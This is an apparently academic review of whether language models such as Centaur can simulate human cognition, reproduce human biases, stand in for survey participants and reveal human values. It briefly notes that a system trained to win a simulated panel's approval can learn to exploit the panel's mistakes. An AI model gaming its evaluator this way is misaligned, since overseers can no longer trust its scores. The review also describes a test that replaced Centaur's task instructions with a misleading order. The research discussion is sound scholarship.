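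Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, obtained worse results from open-loop simulation. In the horizon task, people explore more when they have six choices left, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted real participants about as well as a specialised model did, but its own choices showed neither this effect nor people's growing preference for the better machine. Average earnings can be similar despite such differences. The results also conflict directly with Binz and colleagues' report of a human-like level of exploration.

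Namazova and colleagues also simulated a task in which one machine pays out 80% of the time and the other 20%, until the rates swap after 50 trials. Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, and some of its simulated participants never left the first machine. An instruction-tuned Llama predicted individual choices less well but adapted more convincingly. The reference data for this task came from a simple learning formula, not from people, so the task provides weaker evidence about human likeness than the horizon task does. Centaur made many more errors than people do on a card-sorting test in which the rule changes without warning, a test that Psych-101 does not include.

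A crude model can predict choices well but simulate them badly. Suppose a participant picks the first machine for 55 trials, notices the swap and picks the second for the remaining 45. A model that ignores rewards and assigns a 95% probability to repeating the previous choice correctly predicts 98 of the 99 transitions. Its average negative log-likelihood is 0.08, which means it typically assigns a probability of 92% to the participant's actual choices. When the same model generates its own choices, it changes machines about once in 20 trials, at moments unrelated to the swap. It captures people's tendency to repeat choices but not their reasons for switching. Namazova and colleagues use a model of this type to make the same point.

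A perfect predictor would also be a perfect simulator. The probability of a whole session is the product of the probabilities of its choices, each given the ones before:

*p*(*c*₁, …, *c*ₙ) = *p*(*c*₁) × *p*(*c*₂ | *c*₁) × … × *p*(*c*ₙ | *c*₁, …, *c*ₙ₋₁).

Drawing each choice from the correct probabilities would therefore produce realistic sessions. But an imperfect model relies on the person's real choices during prediction, and a simulation has none. Real choices show whether the person is cautious, stubborn or careless, traits that the model must invent and keep consistent in a simulation. They also replace the model's wrong predictions in the text before it predicts the next choice. In a simulation, a mistaken choice stays in the text, and the model continues from a history that perhaps no person would have produced and that its training never covered.

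### Instructions, shortcuts and memory

Liu and Ding (2025) suspected that Centaur succeeds by exploiting patterns in the transcripts and makes little use of the task. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, they took the four tasks on which it had done best and either removed the instructions, removed everything except the past choices, or replaced the instructions with an order to always output the letter J. (Neuroscience News reported the order as "Choose Option A".) Centaur still beat the specialised models in all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and in two when it had only the past choices. It did best with the original text in every task, so it made some use of the rest of the text.

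Centaur's failure to follow the misleading order is less damaging than it looks. The text after the order still showed a person pressing other keys, so someone asked to predict that person's next key would be right to disregard the order. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) aptly describes Centaur as reading a story about a participant and predicting how it continues, rather than taking part in the experiment. On that description, failing to follow the order is not a prediction error, but it does count against treating Centaur as a participant who can receive new instructions.

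The result with past choices alone is harder to explain away, but it seems not to hold in general. Oh and Gobet altered the text of 27 experiments and measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing survived:

*R* = (ln *k* − altered score) / (ln *k* − original score),

where *k* is the number of options and ln *k* is the score for guessing evenly. An *R* of 1 means that nothing was lost and 0 means no better than guessing. Without instructions, *R* averaged 0.84. When the researchers also replaced the details of stimuli and feedback with vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points", it fell to −0.12, and with past choices alone to −0.26.

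These models clearly rely on what participants saw and were told, at least on average. But missing information alone should only reduce a model to guessing, which would score zero. Scores below zero mean the model made confident wrong predictions, so part of the drop probably comes from the strangeness of the altered text. Oh and Gobet tested their own smaller models, not Centaur itself.

In other tests, Centaur's results were far outside the human range. According to Cathleen O'Grady's report in *Science* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues found that it could recall up to 256 digits and could be prompted to respond in a reaction-time test in 1 millisecond. Psych-101 includes digit span experiments, so Centaur's training data showed how people perform at recalling digits. Fine-tuning taught it to match people on lists like those in the data, but did not give it a limited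 memory that would make it fail as people do on longer ones.

Although the reaction times Centaur writes down can be absurd, its probabilities contain information about human hesitation. Binz and colleagues estimated how long people would take to respond from how evenly Centaur spread its probability over the options, on the principle that people are slower when they are more uncertain. These estimates tracked nearly 4 million real response times better than estimates from Llama or the specialised models.

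### Prediction and explanation

Bowers and colleagues (2025) argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that even a Centaur without these faults would explain little, because successful prediction does not imply explanation. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock, which shows the same time as an analogue one but has a quite different mechanism.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) develop the objection in *Not Even Wrong*. They argue that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, which rule out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, or to retrieve memories of events more easily as time passes. Centaur's method could fit either pattern if the data contained it. Its success therefore shows that behaviour in the 160 experiments is regular enough to predict, but not what produces the regularity. Orr and colleagues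 also point out that people did the original experiments, often with images and time limits, while Centaur read text versions. Nobody had given people the text versions to see whether they would behave the same way.

Binz and colleagues also found that Centaur's internal activity predicted brain scans of people doing the two-step task better than Llama's did. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that other language models could come close to Centaur's fit to behaviour in this task after only retrieving information about the task's structure. It also reports that models without task-specific fine-tuning reached high alignment with brain activity. If quite different systems score similarly, a high score is weak evidence that any of them works as people do.

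The two sides disagree less on the main point than the tone of their exchange suggests. Binz told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur does not yet provide a theory of the mind, "at least not out of the box", and that he hopes it can serve as a benchmark for new theories. Orr and colleagues note that the published paper is more cautious than the first draft, which called Centaur the first true unified model of human cognition.

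Binz and colleagues argue that Centaur is useful for scientific regret minimisation, a method in which a researcher looks for choices that a strong predictor gets right and a theory gets wrong. Such choices are predictable, so the theory's errors on them show that it is missing something and are not just due to noise. They applied the method to an experiment in which people compared two products using ratings of 1 or 0 from four experts of differing reliability. They gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break ties.

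This fitted better than the three strategies in the original study, but Centaur did much better still. The ten choices where the gap was largest all involved people picking the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert favoured it. The researchers therefore replaced the strict rule with a blend. A product with ratings *x*₁ to *x*₄, from the most reliable expert to the least, gets the score

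*σ*(*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂ + 0.25*x*₃ + 0.125*x*₄) + (1 − *σ*)(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ + *x*₄),

where *σ*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on reliability. Take product A, rated 1, 0, 0, 1, and product B, rated 0, 1, 1, 1. Counting gives B the win by 3 to 2, but A scores higher once *σ* exceeds 0.8. On a measure of fit where lower is better, DeepSeek-R1's rule scored 181.7, Centaur 72.5 and the blend 71.7. The blend is as accurate as Centaur, and a person can read it. The researchers improved and scored it on the same small dataset, however, so the match needed testing on new people.

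*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) provides such a test for theories developed on Centaur. The team includes several of Centaur's authors, and Strittmatter also worked on Namazova and colleagues' critique. AI agents proposed theories of how people choose between two products, designed experiments to tell the theories apart, ran them on Centaur and rewrote whichever theory did worse. After 25 rounds, the researchers tested the two surviving theories on ten experiments with people. The better one predicted the share of people choosing each product with a mean squared error of 0.021, a typical error of about 14 percentage points. The two simple heuristics the search started from had errors of 0.110 and 0.161. Theories developed on the human data did only slightly better, at 0.018.

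Jagadish and colleagues explain the success by the search's modest requirements. Centaur has to favour the right theory in a comparison, but it can get the exact proportions wrong. The task also resembled experiments in Psych-101 and had no feedback or dependence between trials, so the weaknesses in Centaur's open-loop behaviour had little chance to appear. This was a single search with starting heuristics that were easy to beat, but it is direct evidence that a model can help people find a theory without containing one itself.

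### Following one person across tasks

Psych-101 records each participant in only one experiment. Centaur can infer that a person is cautious from earlier choices in the same task, but its training data don't show how someone who is cautious in one task behaves in another. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) presented a public dataset of 261,551 decisions by 591 people, each of whom did several of 12 tasks covering slot machines, gambles and delays, learning categories and quantities, and dealings with others. They trained a model, also called Cross-Centaur, to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's choices in another.

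The model used information about the individual. For tasks about gambles and delays, its negative log-likelihood was 0.790 with the right person's earlier behaviour, 0.858 with somebody else's and 0.889 with none. These correspond to typical probabilities of 45%, 42% and 41% for the choices people made, so the gain is small. Cross-Centaur also beat a baseline that the researchers call Centaur. That baseline is Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the original Centaur, which they fine-tuned on Psych-101 themselves, so the result doesn't show that Cross-Centaur would beat the original.

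When Asano and colleagues left a task out of training, Cross-Centaur improved on the baseline for nine of the 12 tasks, mostly by very little, and did worse on the other three, including a choice between gambles. In a two-machine task, its simulated people also differed from one another less than real people do. Building a digital twin, a simulated participant meant to answer as one particular person would, requires this kind of transfer from what the person has done to situations they have not yet faced.

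## What a reproduced bias shows about thinking and about human values

A simulated participant may show a human bias for at least four reasons. The model may be repeating the memorised result of a published study. It may have learned broader regularities from how people write about choices. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, stress that models tend to reproduce the most frequent patterns in their training text. The model may also share a mechanism with people, such as a tendency to attend to some features of a problem and neglect others. Or it may be playing a role because the prompt told it to act like a biased person.

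All four explanations can account for a model reproducing a human bias on one famous problem. They predict different results when researchers change the problem or the model, although more than one could apply to the same model.

| Explanation | Known problem, reworded | New problem | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | The old answer persists where it no longer fits, or the bias disappears | No bias | The bias remains on famous problems |
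| Learned regularities | The bias survives if similar wording is common in human text | The bias appears, often with the wrong size or details | The bias may fade if training rewards correct answers |
| Shared mechanism | The bias survives and varies with the same things as in people | The same | The bias lasts as long as the mechanism does |
| Role-play | The bias follows the instruction | The bias appears even where people show none | The bias grows as models follow instructions better |

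### Old errors and newer models

In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave GPT-3 twelve short problems from the psychology literature. Every answer was either correct or a mistake that people commonly make. Small changes to the problems produced much stranger answers. In one problem, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. Asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. In another, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The tempting answer is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. When Binz and Schulz changed the text so that the bat cost $1 more than the bat, GPT-3 still answered 10 cents, as memorisation would predict. But memorisation doesn't explain everything, because GPT-3 showed only three of six well-known biases in choices between gambles.

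In *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022) used 150 new puzzles modelled on the bat and ball problem and two similar problems. In one, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1 more. People gave the tempting wrong answer 55% of the time, and text-davinci-003 gave it 80% of the time. The rate fell to 15% for ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 and to zero with GPT-4. Because the objects and numbers were new, the models could not have recalled particular answers, though they could have recalled the puzzles' general form.

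The ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning before answering. When the researchers told GPT-4 to give only a short answer, it still got 88% right and gave the tempting wrong answer 10% of the time, so its improvement depended only partly on written reasoning. The error appeared and disappeared as training changed, so finding it in one model was weak evidence of a lasting similarity to people. But people who have learned the trick also stop making the mistake, so its disappearance doesn't prove that GPT-3 made it for a different reason.

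Later models have continued this trend on problems where one answer is clearly better. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, choose more rationally than other models across several families and sizes. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) describes models as consistent, rational agents rather than replicas of human decision-making. The choices of conversational models are less regular. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a simple version of prospect theory predicted them considerably less well than it predicted those of reasoning models.

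Biases in matters of taste have lasted better. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on newly written choices between a standard product and a premium one. They started from a theory of how context affects people. On this theory, a shopper first decides whether jam, say, is a treat or a staple, then pays more attention to quality if it is a treat and to price if it is a staple. The shopper buys the premium jam if

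*α*_Q × (difference in quality) > *α*_P × (difference in price),

where *α*_Q and *α*_P are the weights on quality and price.

Every model chose the premium product more often when the prompt suggested a treat, and on average more than twice as often. Sun and colleagues then varied price and quality separately in ten of the models to see how sensitive the models were to each. Suggesting a treat made the model both less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality in only 26% of the combinations of model and prompt. The figure would have been 25% if each sensitivity had risen or fallen at random. The models thus made the choices the theory predicts, but usually without the changes in sensitivity that are supposed to cause them. Sun and colleagues conclude that models and people decide by different mechanisms. Their conclusion depends on the theory being right about people, because no human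 participants answered the same questions.

Some matches between recent models and human results still look like memorisation. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested simulated people for the default effect, the tendency to keep whichever option is preselected. They showed a strong effect in a classic experiment and none in a new one. A single explanation is therefore unlikely to cover every bias, or even every version of the same bias.

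### Biases in conversation

If a model shares a mechanism with people, its biases should grow and shrink under the same conditions as theirs. Pilli and Nallur (2026) tested this in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*. Each of 1,648 people talked to a chatbot before making a choice. Some answered simple questions, such as whether they liked pop music. Others had to compare several performers, each described in terms of earlier ones, and remember the details. The second group reported much greater mental demand.

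The researchers then gave each person's demographic details and transcript to a model and asked it to respond as that participant. One prompt described the model only as a participant in a study. Another asked it to answer naturally, as a human would. The last told it to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases". The table gives the size of each bias, measured by Cohen's *h*, after the simple and then the complex dialogue. Cohen's *h* compares two proportions. A value of 0 means the wording made no difference, and the maximum of 3.14 means it changed everyone's choice.

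| Problem | People | GPT-4.1, minimal prompt | GPT-4.1, told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice, framed as gains or losses | 0.21, 0.73 | 1.77, 2.45 | 0.69, 0.81 |
| Distance in miles or minutes | 0.29, 0.14 | 0.65, 0.24 | 1.17, 0.93 |
| Travel choice, with or without a green message | 0.23, 0.57 | 2.22, 1.98 | 0.35, 0.74 |
| Status quo in a budget | 0.78, 0.79 | 1.50, 0.89 | 2.78, 2.78 |
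| Status quo in investments | 0.08, 0.04 | 0.15, 0.01 | 2.77, 2.76 |
| Status quo in college jobs | 0.46, 0.58 | 2.78, 2.77 | 2.19, 2.63 |

People showed a statistically significant bias in six of the twelve cases. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.1 matched people on whether there was a bias in nine of the twelve, but it usually made the bias far too large. Telling it to be biased reduced the matches to seven, because it then showed biases that people did not. In the investment problem, this instruction increased its bias from almost none to nearly the maximum, as we would expect if it were role-playing. GPT-5, the newer model, matched people in only four cases with the minimal prompt.

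The complex dialogue strengthened human bias in two problems, the risky choice and the travel choice. With the minimal prompt, GPT-4.1 reproduced the change in the risky choice but not in the travel choice, and its status quo bias in the budget problem fell sharply, while people's did not. When told to be biased, it matched the increase in the travel choice but showed no significant increase in the risky choice. GPT-5's biases tended to change in the opposite direction to people's. According to the paper's abstract, the models reproduce how complexity affects bias, but these results don't fully support that claim.

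Seeing the transcript did improve GPT-4.1's accuracy in predicting individuals' choices on two problems, from 47% to 63% for the travel choice and from 62% to 76% for investments. But when Pilli and Nallur replaced participants' replies with random text, overall accuracy hardly changed. The model was apparently using the form of the conversation and little of what participants had said.

### When simulated answers are evidence about people

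Few studies compare models with people on new problems. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 53 studies that compared models with human participants, and only one of the 53 tested the models on novel scenarios. The paper also reports that in a set of 156 replications, models produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none, so the false positives in the conversation study are not unusual.

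Hullman and colleagues set two conditions for using simulated answers in place of human ones, one of which is that the model's training data must not include the scenarios the researcher wants to draw conclusions about. Success on familiar scenarios would exaggerate the model's accuracy on others. When the aim is to measure accuracy, researchers can avoid this problem by randomly sampling from a defined set of scenarios, as Manning and Horton did with their games.

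The model's errors must also not distort the quantity being studied. Suppose a model overestimates donations by $2 for supporters of one party and underestimates them by $2 for supporters of the other. With equal numbers of each, its average error is zero, but its estimate of the gap between the parties is wrong by $4. High accuracy doesn't prevent such distortion. In one demonstration that Hullman and colleagues describe, a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet the resulting 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Researchers can rarely show the errors are harmless without collecting the human answers the simulation was meant to replace.

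### Why choices do not reveal values

Even a perfect prediction of someone's choices would not reveal what they value. Suppose Maria divides a budget between safer cars and safer highways. She gives cars 60% when their present share is 60%, but 50% when it is 50%. She may have a settled view about road safety that status quo bias distorts. She may dislike disruption, so that keeping the present budget is no mistake. Or she may treat the present budget as a sign of what experts recommend. A system acting for her should correct for her tendency to keep the present budget if it is a bias, but respect it if she values continuity.

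Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that this ambiguity is general. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which represents the person's goals, and a planner *p*, which turns goals into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. If *π* is what the person does in every situation, the pair fits whenever

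*p*(*R*) = *π*.

Any *R* can be paired with a planner so that the two fit *π*, because the planner can ignore *R* and always produce *π*. This holds even if the observer knows *π* completely, so watching the person for longer cannot help.

Maria's choices are consistent with her being perfectly rational, if her only goal is to make exactly those choices. They are also consistent with her having no goals and acting from fixed habits, or with her always picking the worst option by her own standards.

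Preferring the simplest account does not single out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and goals. Any account that fits has to contain enough information to reproduce *π*, and the absurd accounts need hardly anything more, so they are among the simplest. A sensible account also has to specify which choices are errors and how large the errors are, which probably makes it longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and do not prove it. Simplicity also cannot separate a sensible account from its exact opposite, because reversing both the goals and the planner takes only a short instruction.

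Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that values are unknowable. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that behaviour alone does not supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. Some are easy to accept. In Oprea's experiment, for example, hardly any goal would justify valuing a certain $22.50 at less than $22.50. In Maria's case, a researcher could show her both answers and ask whether she stands by them. If she replies that the split should have been the same, that is evidence of bias rather than a love of continuity. Relying on her reply means assuming that her considered judgement counts for more than her first choice. That judgement also has to be stable, but people's assessments of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

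Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help show what they value. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice calls a bet at poker, and might want either to win money or to flatter Bob by losing to him. She probably wants the money if she calls because her cards look strong, and probably wants to flatter Bob if she calls because his confidence suggests that he will win. A simulated Alice that makes the same call by some other process doesn't provide this evidence about her motive. Whether a model and a person share the same mechanisms therefore matters for learning about human values as well as for psychology.

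### Models as stand-ins for people's values

Unlike a program that sees only choices, a language model is trained on text in which people explain, regret and criticise decisions, and it might have learned normative assumptions from that text. But according to *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025), a 2024 study by Liu and colleagues found that models treat people as highly rational decision-makers. A model that treated Maria this way would interpret her attachment to the present budget as one of her values, when it might be a mistake.

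Moral choices raise a similar difficulty. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. In their first study, which used 22 dilemmas and a representative US sample of 285, the models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. They also showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for inaction even when action would have better consequences. A second study, with 490 people, found the same omission bias. Every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", which people did not, so rephrasing a question about the same action could reverse the model's advice.

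Omission bias might partly reflect a value, since many people believe that doing harm is worse than allowing it, but a model that exaggerates the bias misrepresents those people. A preference for the word "no" is much harder to defend as anyone's value. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgements.

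Digital twins are meant to capture the values of particular people. Two early studies reported that twins were 85% and 88% as accurate as people repeating their own earlier answers, but both studies relied on well-known surveys and experiments. Peng and colleagues ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people and 164 outcomes. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then compared the twin's answers in the new studies with the person's. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale's range, so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. The correlation between the twins' answers and the people's answers measures how well the twins capture differences between people.

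| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The extra data helped the twins rank people but barely brought their answers closer to the ones those people gave. Peng and colleagues identify five distortions. Twins varied less than people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they relied heavily on demographic stereotypes. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They were also too rational and too well informed, much like the hyper-accurate crowds in Aher and colleagues' study. Their opinions were skewed, for example toward accepting hiring by algorithm, so a developer who consulted twins about AI in hiring would hear more approval than the real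 people would give.

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, found a similar limit when models simulated AI researchers. They asked models to approach a new research problem as a particular researcher would, and another model scored the results from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 scored 3.03 for matching the researcher's way of framing problems when it had no information about the person, 3.02 when it had the researcher's papers on earlier topics, and 3.55 when it had papers on the same topic as the test. The papers helped when the model could reuse their content, but not when it had to apply the researcher's way of thinking to a new subject.

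### Using simulated judgements with human data

The best case for simulated judgements is practical. An AI system acts far more often, in training or afterwards, than its developers can ask people for their opinions. A simulated panel could assess each action, represent people unlike the developers, and consider situations too harmful to put real participants in. Even if it is wrong about individuals, the panel is useful if it improves on the alternative, which may be one model's own judgement or a developer's guess. Peng and colleagues estimate that the average answer from their twins was about as close to the human average as a sample of ten people would be. Hullman and colleagues cite two large collections of experiments in which simulated and human effects correlated at about 0.5 and 0.85, although the models overestimated the size of the effects.

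Training a system to win such a panel's approval is riskier than consulting the panel, because the system can learn to exploit the panel's mistakes. A developer who consults the panel can still check an important decision with real people.

Hullman and colleagues recommend combining simulated answers with human ones through statistical calibration. One method is prediction-powered inference, which Horton and colleagues also suggest. For an average, the estimate is

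*Ȳ* − *λ*(*F*ₙ − *F*_N),

where *Ȳ* is the average answer from *n* real people, *F*ₙ is the average simulated answer for the same people, and *F*_N is the average from a much larger simulated sample. Suppose real people give cars 55% of the budget on average, their simulated counterparts give 62%, and the larger sample gives 60%. With *λ* set to 1, the estimate is 55 − (62 − 60), or 53%, whereas the large simulated sample alone would have given 60%. Researchers choose *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible, and it falls towards zero if the simulated answers carry little information.

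The human participants must come from the population of interest, and adding simulated responses has so far improved precision only modestly. In a study of moral dilemmas, adding 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions.

Calibration also only brings the simulation closer to the answers that people give. If Maria and others are mistaken in favouring the present budget, the corrected estimate will contain the same mistake. To find out what people value, researchers would also have to collect their considered judgements, for example by showing them how their answers changed depending on which option was presented as the status quo, and asking which answer they stand by.
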